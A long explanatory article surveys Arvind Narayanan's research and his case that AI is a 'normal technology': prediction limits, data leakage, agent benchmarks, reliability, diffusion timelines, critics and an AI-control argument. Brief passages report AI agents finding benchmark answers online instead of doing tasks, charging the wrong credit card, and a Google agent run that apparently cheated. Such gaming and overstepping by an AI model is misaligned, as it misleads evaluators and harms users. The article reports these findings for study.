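# Arvind Narayanan's case that AI is a normal technology, not an existential threat

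## Who is Arvind Narayanan, and what did his research find about claims made for AI?

Arvind Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton University who argues that artificial intelligence is a "normal technology." By this he means that AI may transform society as electricity did, but over decades, through human institutions, and as a tool that people keep under control. He thinks it is a mistake to plan around a scenario in which superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than people at nearly everything, suddenly arrives, escapes its makers and endangers humanity.

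He came to this view after years of studying more ordinary failures in privacy and fairness. According to the biography for his 2026 keynote at a leading machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he ran a project that uncovered how companies collect personal data and was among the first to show that machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) reflects cultural stereotypes. He directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and has been a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of research on AI risk. He has done most of his work on AI's limits with Sayash Kapoor, whom Princeton Engineering's *'AI Snake Oil'* describes as a former Facebook engineer and Princeton doctoral student.

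### The 2019 talk

The partnership grew out of a talk that Narayanan gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in November 2019. He put the slides online expecting a handful of readers, but people downloaded them tens of thousands of times. Within two days he had 40 to 50 invitations to turn them into an article or a book, as he and Kapoor recall in AI Snake Oil, the newsletter they later started. Narayanan later repeated the talk for a general audience, as Hulette (2021) reported in *How to Recognize AI Snake Oil*.

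In *How to recognize AI snake oil*, Narayanan described software sold to employers that scored job applicants' personality and suitability from a 30-second video. It used their body language and speech patterns and ignored what they said. He called it "essentially an elaborate random number generator". He guessed that people buy such products because "AI" is an umbrella term. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a real achievement and has nothing in common with a tool marketed as predicting job performance, but sellers can call both AI.

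So he sorted applications by the kind of task they attempt. He saw fast and genuine progress in perception, such as recognising faces or transcribing speech, because each question has a right answer and a machine can learn to find it from enough data. He worried about face recognition because it works too well. He thought software that automates judgement, such as flagging hate speech or grading essays, was improving but would never be perfect, since reasonable people disagree about the correct decision. He called it "fundamentally dubious" to predict social outcomes, such as who will commit another crime, who will do well in a job or which children are at risk. He saw no real improvement in these predictions, however much data was used. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term predictive AI for software that forecasts a person's future in order to decide how to treat them. They distinguish it from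 generative AI, the models that produce text, images or code.

Narayanan made the testable claim that, for predicting social outcomes, AI is not substantially better than hand scoring with a few features. One of his examples was COMPAS, a tool that American courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. It used 137 features and was right in 65% of cases, give or take a point. A simple regression using only age and number of prior offences was right in 67%, give or take two. Even the 65% is probably too high, because the data record arrests rather than crimes, so part of the accuracy comes from predicting whom the police will arrest. Narayanan granted that simple formulas often beat trained experts, whose judgements vary from one day to the next. He wanted scoring systems more like penalty points on a driving licence, which drivers can see and count for themselves.

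### The Fragile Families Challenge

The talk centered on a mass prediction experiment reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), which Narayanan co-authored with many others. The experiment used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had followed the families from each child's birth to age 15 through interviews, tests and home visits. Nobody outside the study had yet seen the age-15 data, which made a fair prediction contest possible.

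The organisers gave entrants 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine, plus the age-15 outcomes for half of the families. Entrants had to predict six outcomes for the other half: the child's grades, the child's grit, eviction, material hardship, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had taken part in job training. In 2017, 160 teams sent in valid entries, many of them using machine-learning methods that aim purely at accuracy. The organisers scored each entry on families whose outcomes they had kept back until the end:

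R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is what happened to a family, ŷ is the team's prediction, and ȳ is the average in the teams' training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. Narayanan thought most people would intuitively expect the winners to score between 0.5 and 0.8.

The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A benchmark model with four variables (the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education, and a measure of the same outcome at age nine) did only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others. The teams' predictions were also much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. Every team predicted poorly for some families, typically those where something unusual had happened, such as an eviction.

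Narayanan said flatly in his slides that AI "can't predict social outcomes". Salganik and colleagues were more cautious, because they had tested six outcomes for one group of people in one study, and they expected predictability to vary elsewhere. The teams also used the methods of 2017. But the error depended heavily on which family a team was predicting and only weakly on the technique it used, which suggests that the teams needed more information about the families rather than a better algorithm. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues later interviewed 40 families from the study in depth for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), and they think the sources of unpredictability they found may apply broadly.

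### Against predictive optimisation

Many institutions act on such forecasts anyway. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), which Narayanan co-wrote, coined the term "predictive optimisation" for using machine learning to forecast something about an individual and then making a decision about that individual based on the forecast. The team read 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 real applications, and examined eight consequential ones, including COMPAS, a child-maltreatment screening tool, a hiring platform and a lender's credit model. They checked each of the eight against seven objections.

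Some of the objections concern the forecast itself. Epic, a large American health-software company, advertised a tool for predicting sepsis with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. (AUC is the chance that a tool ranks a patient who falls ill above one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5.) After hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool, an outside study measured an AUC of 0.63. Another tool, for pre-trial detention, was used in places where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so its risk thresholds led to too many people being jailed. Performance can also differ between demographic groups in ways that no statistical adjustment can fix.

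The other objections would apply even if the predictions were perfect. A court that sets high bail because it expects a defendant to reoffend can make reoffending more likely. Optum, a health company, wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need but predicted healthcare costs instead, which understate the needs of people who have trouble getting care. A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients a reason to let their kidneys fail early. People may also have no way to appeal. A Dutch algorithm for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused 30,000 parents, often based on incorrect data and with no recourse, and the government resigned over it. Proper appeals need staff and time, which uses up the savings that led people to adopt the system.

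*AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, from AI as Normal Technology, reports that every objection applied to every application. However, Wang and colleagues marked some of the evidence as partial or circumstantial, often because developers disclose so little. They conclude that any such system should be considered illegitimate by default until its developer shows how it avoids the flaws.

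### Data leakage and the civil-war papers

In autumn 2020 Narayanan and Salganik taught a course called Limits to Prediction, which Kapoor took. Nearly every attempt to forecast social life that the class read about had met similar limits. The one exception was civil war prediction, where recent papers reported that machine learning far outperformed older statistical methods. Kapoor and Narayanan investigated why.

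In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found 124 papers in a literature search and kept the 12 that predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data, and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors, and they were the only four that had found complex machine learning superior. In each case the error was data leakage, meaning that information from the test had been used in training. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* compares it to giving away the answers before an exam.

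Kapoor and Narayanan corrected mundane errors in four papers published in top political-science journals. Datasets on countries and wars have gaps, which researchers fill with estimates computed from the rest of the data. One team filled the gaps in its training and test data together, so the training data contained information from the test data. Two others wrongly reused a dataset that someone had already filled in. The fourth gave its model variables that were proxies for the outcome it was supposed to predict. After the corrections, the complex models did no better than decades-old logistic regression in three of the papers, and in the remaining one their lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 on the AUC scale.

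Kapoor and Narayanan also collected reviews from other disciplines and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields, including 156 of 171 papers reviewed in law. The pair call such a total a vast underestimate in AI as Normal Technology's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*. The list counts only what reviewers happened to look for, so it gives no error rate for science as a whole, and a paper with leakage may still have reached a true conclusion. Narayanan admits to several failures of this kind in his own applied work.

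### Testing AI agents

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the public argument shifted to generative AI, and the Princeton group moved on to AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored test tasks. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, was an early attack on these comparisons, and Princeton University's *SAgE*, the group's research page, lists it among the main projects. The Working Prototype's *Build for reliability*, a guide for people who build agents, repeats the paper's main complaints. Leaderboards ranked agents on accuracy, not cost. Many benchmarks kept no tasks back, so an agent could do well by memorising them. Research teams also used such different set-ups that nobody could compare their scores.

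The group then built the kind of evaluation it had found missing. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, for a total of 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. They also varied the scaffold, the layer of prompts, tools and control code that turns a model into an agent. In 21 of 36 comparisons, setting a model to reason for longer did not make it more accurate. On one web benchmark, two pairings of model and scaffold scored two percentage points apart, though one cost $171 to run and the other $1,577.

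The team read the agents' logs and found behavior that the scores didn't show. In eight cases, an agent found the benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task. Agents booking flights sometimes charged the wrong credit card. A typical web benchmark gives a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's card number. The team also found that a ready-made customer-service agent in its own tests had real benchmark questions among its worked examples, so it discarded that agent's results.

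HAL's low scores can understate what AI models are able to do, however. One of its benchmarks, CORE-Bench, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. When the team ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a newer scaffold (the software that lets a model act as an agent) and fixed a few grading errors by hand, the score rose so sharply that they declared the benchmark solved, according to Princeton University's *HAL* website.

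### The capability-reliability gap

Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what a system can do at its best and what it does correctly every time the capability-reliability gap. An agent that scores 70% might handle 70% of tasks perfectly every time, or it might fail any task at random three times in ten. A business could hand over work to the first kind of agent but hardly to the second, yet both get the same score on an ordinary benchmark.

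In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how reliable AI agents are, drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on a general-assistant benchmark and a simulated airline service desk. Each agent attempted each task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were. They used the results to calculate twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

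The authors tried to measure consistent outcomes separately from skill. An agent that succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task scores (2p − 1)² for that task. It scores 1 if it succeeds five times out of five, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because it is perfectly consistent. This keeps the measure independent of accuracy, as the authors intended, but an agent that improves from always failing to usually succeeding can appear to lose consistency. That may help explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency.

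Accuracy rose sharply over 24 months, while Narayanan puts the rise in overall reliability at five or ten percentage points in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did worse when the same request was worded differently. Newer models estimated their overall chances of success much more accurately than older ones, but on the general-assistant tasks they were not noticeably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Newer models also broke far fewer safety rules. Safety here means limited damage when something goes wrong, and does not cover alignment, which is whether an AI system's own goals and behaviour match what people intend. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters.

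This is good evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge, but weaker evidence about how fast reliability is improving in general. The team tested only two benchmarks, and the airline one shrank to 26 tasks because 24 of the original 50 contained errors. They also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, which is a significant limitation given the CORE-Bench episode. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the same four dimensions and adds two for agents that keep memories or act on the outside world: whether they can recover and whether people can govern them. It also warns that rankings of agents change with the choice of tasks and judges.

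In *New Paper*, the post that accompanied their first draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also doubted that agents would reach full reliability in about three years, as they would if the trend continued in a straight line. They expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. For unsupervised work with high stakes, they think accuracy must reach somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% before unreliability stops mattering. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course for that level, but acknowledge that this is a forecast.

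### Open-world evaluations

Benchmarks are also poorly suited to the most impressive tasks agents now do, which are too long and expensive to run hundreds of times. Companies instead publish accounts of a single run, in which one agent attempts one very large task and the experimenter describes what happened. In 2026 Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues named these "open-world evaluations" and proposed that the field develop proper norms for them.

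Google supplied a test case that May, when it announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Writing with three colleagues, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, went through the announcement. The single prompt ran to many thousands of lines, and Google had not disclosed how many attempts it took to write. In an earlier run the agents had apparently cheated, after which the team added safeguards and started again. Students write toy operating systems for coursework and many are online, yet Google reported no check for copying. It published neither the prompt nor the code nor the logs, so no outsider could look. (Narayanan had already backed a 2024 open letter asking AI companies for a legal safe harbour for independent testers.)

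They gave Google credit for disclosing the cost, which many companies leave out, and accepted the run as part of "mounting evidence" that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks without getting stuck. But they complained that nobody independent had checked the run.

### The book, and a new name for the newsletter

Most general readers know this work through *AI Snake Oil*, the book that Narayanan and Kapoor published on 24 September 2024. They discussed it soon afterwards with Hendrix (2024), in a piece also titled *AI Snake Oil*. They criticize predictive AI most harshly, citing the Fragile Families Challenge and the failed tools. They present generative AI as a real advance that companies released carelessly, since a chatbot learns to produce plausible text rather than true statements. They also argue that AI content moderation cannot rescue social media, because the hard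 part is deciding what the rules should be. In the chapter on existential risk, they call the rogue AI scenario speculative and say they would rather defend against people who misuse the technology. Princeton's engineering school, Narayanan's employer, called the book "acclaimed". The pair were already known as debunkers. A year earlier, Matsakis (2023), in *The Princeton researchers calling out 'AI snake oil'*, had described them stepping in as "the voices of reason" when a study that seemed to show ChatGPT getting dumber went viral.

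The chapters on generative AI are now the most out of date. They describe chatbots that produce fluent text with no means of checking it, but agents can now search, run code and test their own results. In the HAL logs, agents that took steps to verify their work were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed. The chapters also describe a tool that needs a person at every turn, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor now accept that agents can run unattended for long periods. The warning about confident mistakes has held up better, as the reliability results show, and the case against predictive AI never depended on how good chatbots were.

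In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology", which by their own account quickly became the most influential thing either of them had done. On 9 September 2025 they renamed the newsletter after it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained that *AI Snake Oil* had dealt with the present and the near term, and that they now meant to write about the medium-term future and expand the essay into a book for 2027. Much of the new work concerns diffusion, the process by which use of a technology spreads and organisations, habits and laws adapt to it.

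## Why does he expect AI's effects to take decades?

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor mean the title as a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a prescription for how people should treat it. They were stating a worldview, so they did not answer every rival argument or put probabilities on their forecasts, which describe what they see as the median outcome. They expect AI to change work profoundly eventually. Their most debated claim is that the large economic effects will take decades, however fast the models improve.

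### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from discovery to economic effect into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process that follows.

Researchers slow invention by crowding around popular ideas. The field sidelined neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect it may now be stuck on the transformer, the design behind current language models. Hardware and its cost also limit progress. But they put little weight on the invention stage, because they think their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

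Innovation is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions and collect better data. This took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. Much of a firm's knowledge is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the loop in each industry or even each company. The gap between what AI can do and what it can do reliably slows progress further.

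Adoption depends on people changing how they work, which takes time even if the product is free. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The personal computer had reached just 20% of adults after three years, but it was expensive, and Narayanan and Kapoor think its owners may have used it more intensively.

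Diffusion is the slowest stage. Narayanan's main example is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through gears and belts. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with electric power and left everything else alone, which gained them little. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", according to the economic historian Paul David. The gains came once owners saw that they could send electric power wherever they needed it and rearranged the whole factory around the production line. That meant hiring and training workers differently and giving them more autonomy.

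In his July 2026 keynote, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan compared the idea that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers to the failed swap of power sources. He said the reorganisation of work around AI had not really begun, even in software engineering, where people adopted agents early.

The comparison shows why a powerful technology can disappoint for years, but it is weaker evidence for how many years. Factory owners had to rebuild their premises, while an office can change its software in an afternoon. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that organisations, laws and habits were the slow part, and that computers and the internet also took decades. Regulation can also slow adoption, and they point to medical-device approval and to the old-fashioned regression models that most institutions still used for high-stakes predictions about people.

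### What benchmark scores leave out

If the pace of AI's effects depends on products and organisations, test scores are a poor guide to it. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which rewards recalling and applying memorised information, something language models do well. But lawyers also prepare filings and choose strategies, and reasonable lawyers disagree about the right way to do both. Software that sorts legal requests by area of law is easy to score but would hardly transform the profession.

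Narayanan and Kapoor think that in most other fields, too, the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles professional work. Forecasts have the same problem. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer trials in which professionals use a tool under realistic conditions. Those trials generally found modest benefits, though the two summarized them in early 2025, before agents could work alone for most of a day.

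### Why no laboratory milestone would bring sudden change

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most of what people can, would not be the turning point that many people in the industry expect. They made this case in *AGI is not a milestone*, which they wrote in May 2025, when some commentators were calling OpenAI's o3 model a kind of AGI. The atomic bomb was a real milestone for its builders because nobody could miss the explosion and it changed the world at once. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people could miss the arrival of AGI and that it would not change the world immediately.

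In 2018 OpenAI defined AGI as AI that works largely on its own and does better than people at most work of economic value. Whether a system meets that definition depends on the world as much as on the system. An AI cannot replace a medical researcher, for example, unless society lets it run large experiments on people. No laboratory test could therefore establish in advance that a system is AGI. The work that has economic value also changes, since a task loses value once machines do it cheaply, and people shift to other work.

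Narayanan and Kapoor allowed for one possible exception, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design successively better AI systems. They doubted that this could speed up research without limit, and thought products and adoption would still move at human speed. But they acknowledged that they could be wrong, in which case there might be "some discontinuities in impact", and they called for early-warning systems.

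By the 2026 keynote, Narayanan was taking the companies' self-improvement plans seriously. He complained that people conflate self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence, though none of them guarantees any of the others. "Self-improvement" itself could mean a model that tries many small changes to its own design and keeps what works, or one that replaces the creativity of every AI researcher. He expects near-term self-improvement to improve things that are easy to check, such as speed and efficiency. Curing cancer would still require clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. So he doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work.

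However, he limited the framework at the start of the talk, calling it correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", with self-improvement as his example. Ten months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had said their thesis held "even in the face of hypothetical developments such as self-improvement", though they admitted in a footnote that achieving it would make them more likely to be wrong. These statements are in tension, because the framework hardly needs an exception for self-improvement unless self-improvement could overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory. If it could, the forecast of decades depends partly on self-improvement staying weak.

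### How far AI research has automated itself

The most detailed account from inside a company is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In one project, AI agents used $18,000 of computing to close 97% of the gap between a weak and a strong result on a safety problem. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

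Anthropic also found a bottleneck of the kind Narayanan describes: people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. It cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging make up perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, integrating and taking responsibility for it. If coding and debugging took no time, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast. But in a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. By the same arithmetic, that requires AI to speed up at least three-quarters of the work. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and its staff are not typical software engineers. Still, a gain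 anywhere near that size would mean AI was speeding up much more of the job than coding and debugging.

The remaining gap between AI models and human researchers is in judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked its models for a better next step. Its best model improved on the researcher's choice 64% of the time. When the researcher had already chosen well, the models suggested a better step only about 20% of the time.

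A test by Narayanan's own group, outside the company, produced less favorable results. The group took research questions from machine-learning papers that were not yet public, gave AI agents a few thousand dollars to work on them, and had people who knew each problem well judge the results. It chose this method over submitting AI-written papers to conferences because reviewing there is erratic and an acceptance does not show how many submissions failed first. The agents did all the engineering on two of the questions, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists creativity and judgement among the current limitations, and the group wants to measure how quickly better training can overcome them.

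OpenAI's data fit the same pattern. The number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, but tasks that are hard to automate could slow progress as they take up more of the researchers' time. AI is clearly speeding up AI research, but nobody has yet shown it replacing the researchers.

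Even if AI could fully automate its own improvement, that would not settle the argument about the economy. Anthropic, which takes that possibility more seriously than Narayanan does, agrees that self-improvement alone would not immediately change how factories, societies or markets work. More intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. But Anthropic expects major changes even if models stopped improving today, and cannot say what happens to an economy in which human labour is no longer competitive.

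### Is adoption already fast?

The writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote the best-known reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which AI Futures Project published in the summer of 2025. The group had also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Alexander argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying a sepsis tool, when the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads. Doctors and lawyers started using ChatGPT without waiting for their institutions, sometimes against company policy. He cites one study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

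Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deployment is different from diffusion. A company can put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. That is so far below Alexander's 76% that the two surveys must have covered different people or different questions, and neither shows how often a chatbot's answer changed a treatment.

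Use of thinking models rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This supports the pair's view that product design, not capability, was the obstacle, but it also shows that a company can remove such an obstacle with one release. Alexander also points out that hours of use can understate a technology's effects. For example, people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in one sitting.

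Alexander disagrees more deeply about self-improvement, which he expects within two to ten years. He thinks the adopters that matter most are AI companies, followed by governments and the military. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use AI, so the usual barriers to adoption barely apply to them. He thinks that once they have superintelligence, it could help overcome the remaining barriers, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. He also rejects the lesson from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades spent on self-driving cars may reflect how inefficiently today's AI learns from data.

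Narayanan and Kapoor say their view does not depend on whether AI can improve itself, because a better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system. The two sides disagree about those obstacles. Alexander's case is stronger for obstacles that people can be persuaded to remove, such as a licensing rule or a firm's purchasing policy, than for those they cannot, such as the time a drug takes to show its side effects.

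In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor noted that ChatGPT's growth had apparently slowed: it reached 100 million users in its first two months, but only 200 million a year later. By late 2025 OpenAI was reporting about 800 million weekly users. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own standard, though, the number of users is a poor measure of how deeply people have changed their work.

Large software jobs that people had long put off are better evidence that work has changed. Anthropic reports that Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026, cutting one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. The episode shows how much AI can shorten the coding part of the job. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because anyone can check the result by counting errors, and the work took place inside an AI company,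 where Alexander expects the barriers to be lowest.

### What the job figures show

If AI were transforming the economy quickly, the effects should be visible in employment. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan reported that the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers, accepted their view of the labour market. American unemployment was below 5%, economic growth was average, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

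The job figures were less reassuring by November. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–19 trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers said the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place". In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while across the broader economy it had barely changed.

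In the keynote, Narayanan said the data contradict the idea that coding agents reduce the need for engineers, because every company his team examined that blamed AI for layoffs was under financial pressure. But looking at layoffs would not detect jobs that firms never filled.

But the figures cannot show that AI is the cause. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of huge pandemic-era hiring as possible contributors. The timing also gives reason for doubt, because the core white-collar sectors had been losing jobs since late 2022, according to Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026). ChatGPT first appeared then, years before agents could do long tasks. The 1.5 million figure is also measured against a projection of the old trend, so it depends on the assumption that the trend would have continued.

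Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people use Claude for. In the occupations most exposed to AI, they found no detectable effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023, concentrated among the lowest earners. If they are right, AI affected workers' pay before it had any visible effect on employment. Their data stop before 2026, when agents improved most.

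### The 2024 doubts about scaling

Narayanan and Kapoor have been less accurate about how fast the technology itself would advance. In 2024 they wrote that developers might be able to make models a couple of orders of magnitude bigger, or might already have reached the limit. They argued that high-quality training data were running short, and that the "scaling laws" predicted only that larger models would get better at guessing the next word, which didn't guarantee that new abilities would keep appearing. They leaned towards the view that language models would eventually plateau, and saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would produce AGI.

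By the end of the year they had softened this view. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote that it was premature to declare scaling over. They expected rapid but uneven gains from letting models reason for longer, mostly in areas with clear right answers, such as coding and mathematics. At the time, the best agent scored 38% on their CORE-Bench benchmark, which they later declared solved.

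The later essay has held up much better than the first. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 its models could do software tasks that take a person four minutes, and that two years later they could do tasks that take 12 hours. Anyone who took the first essay as a reason to expect a plateau was badly misled. Its narrow claim about scaling alone is harder to judge, because companies also added reasoning, tools and new kinds of training. This progress doesn't contradict the argument about diffusion, which assumes that capabilities will keep rising, but it is a reason to be wary when the pair predict that a particular technical limit will last.

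### Does the thesis fit any outcome?

Some critics complain that "normal" is too broad. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* discusses an interview in which Narayanan imagined AI systems advising chief executives on most or all of their big decisions. The post argues that such systems would be AGI or very close to it, and that it is odd to call that future normal.

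Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the core of their thesis is a causal framework, not a way of sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. In this framework, a long chain connects new capabilities to social effects, and people can intervene at many points along it. They call this a "very weak claim", almost a tautology to anyone who shares it, and say it is worth stating only because people who believe superintelligence is imminent reject it.

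This answers the complaint about the word, but not the bigger problem that the weak claim cannot support the forecast of decades. A chain with four stages could take four years or 40. The forecast therefore depends on the history of electricity and the other evidence about obstacles. The pair also treat the thesis partly as advice and say that human choices could still bring about a radically different future, including the one in *AI 2027*, so if that future arrived, they could attribute it to bad choices.

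The forecast itself is easier to test. When *AI 2027* asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor said it would look pretty much like 2025. Narayanan has also said that reorganising work will take decades and has barely started even in software. If software companies reorganised themselves around AI within a few years, and other industries soon followed, he would be wrong about the timing, even if every step went through the four stages he described.

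## Why does he think people can keep control of advanced AI?

Slow diffusion gives people time to adjust to AI, but the time is worth little if the systems end up beyond anyone's control. Narayanan has a separate argument for why that need not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor say a reader can accept their economics and reject their view of safety, or the reverse, because the two cases share only a few premises. The one about control goes roughly like this:

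1. The thing to worry about is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Intelligence is something else.
2. People get their power from knowledge and tools, and biology doesn't set the limit. AI is one of the tools, so better AI makes people more capable as well.
3. "Superintelligence", as people usually conceive of it, is therefore incoherent. There is no single scale on which a machine could sit far above people who use such machines themselves.
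4. AI will probably go on getting more capable indefinitely, but people can limit how much power it has, using safeguards outside the system.
5. So people can keep control of an AI even if they have not managed to align it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach AI control. They think people who fear superintelligence give up too early on keeping power away from a very capable system, and so rely entirely on giving it the right goals.

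### Is intelligence power?

Narayanan's October 2026 interview on The Ezra Klein Show is titled *Intelligence Isn't Power*, after the first premise. According to the show's summary, he thinks AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies that people have a road map for dealing with it.

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object to ranking species on a scale of intelligence, as writers on superintelligence often do when they place a future AI far above humans. They argue that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species this way, let alone measured it. They also argue that modern people are already superintelligent by the standards of someone from before technology. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but knowledge and technology have given them the power to alter the planet's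 climate.

Some critics find this bizarre. They say that a person is plainly smarter than a mouse, and that a quality with many dimensions can still allow a ranking. They also ask where the technology came from, if not from intelligence. Both points are fair, but their effect on the argument is limited, because Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that AI's capabilities will keep rising and base their case on limiting its power.

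The comparison between AI and people is a bigger problem. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI". Critics reply that this is true by definition, since any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the person using it. Chess is a difficult case for their view. For years after losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov argued that a human and a computer together could beat the best computer alone. By about 2013 the human added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a chess player can now hardly do better than defer to the machine. If other fields go the same way, people with AI will still match AI, but only by doing whatever it recommends, which is a poor basis for control.

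In his July 2026 keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan put the point more as a goal. He described a race between people who use AI and AI systems acting alone. He thinks people can ensure they win, though he allowed that this might become impossible in some distant future. This claim is weaker than saying superintelligence makes no sense, and it is easier to defend.

### Two predictions

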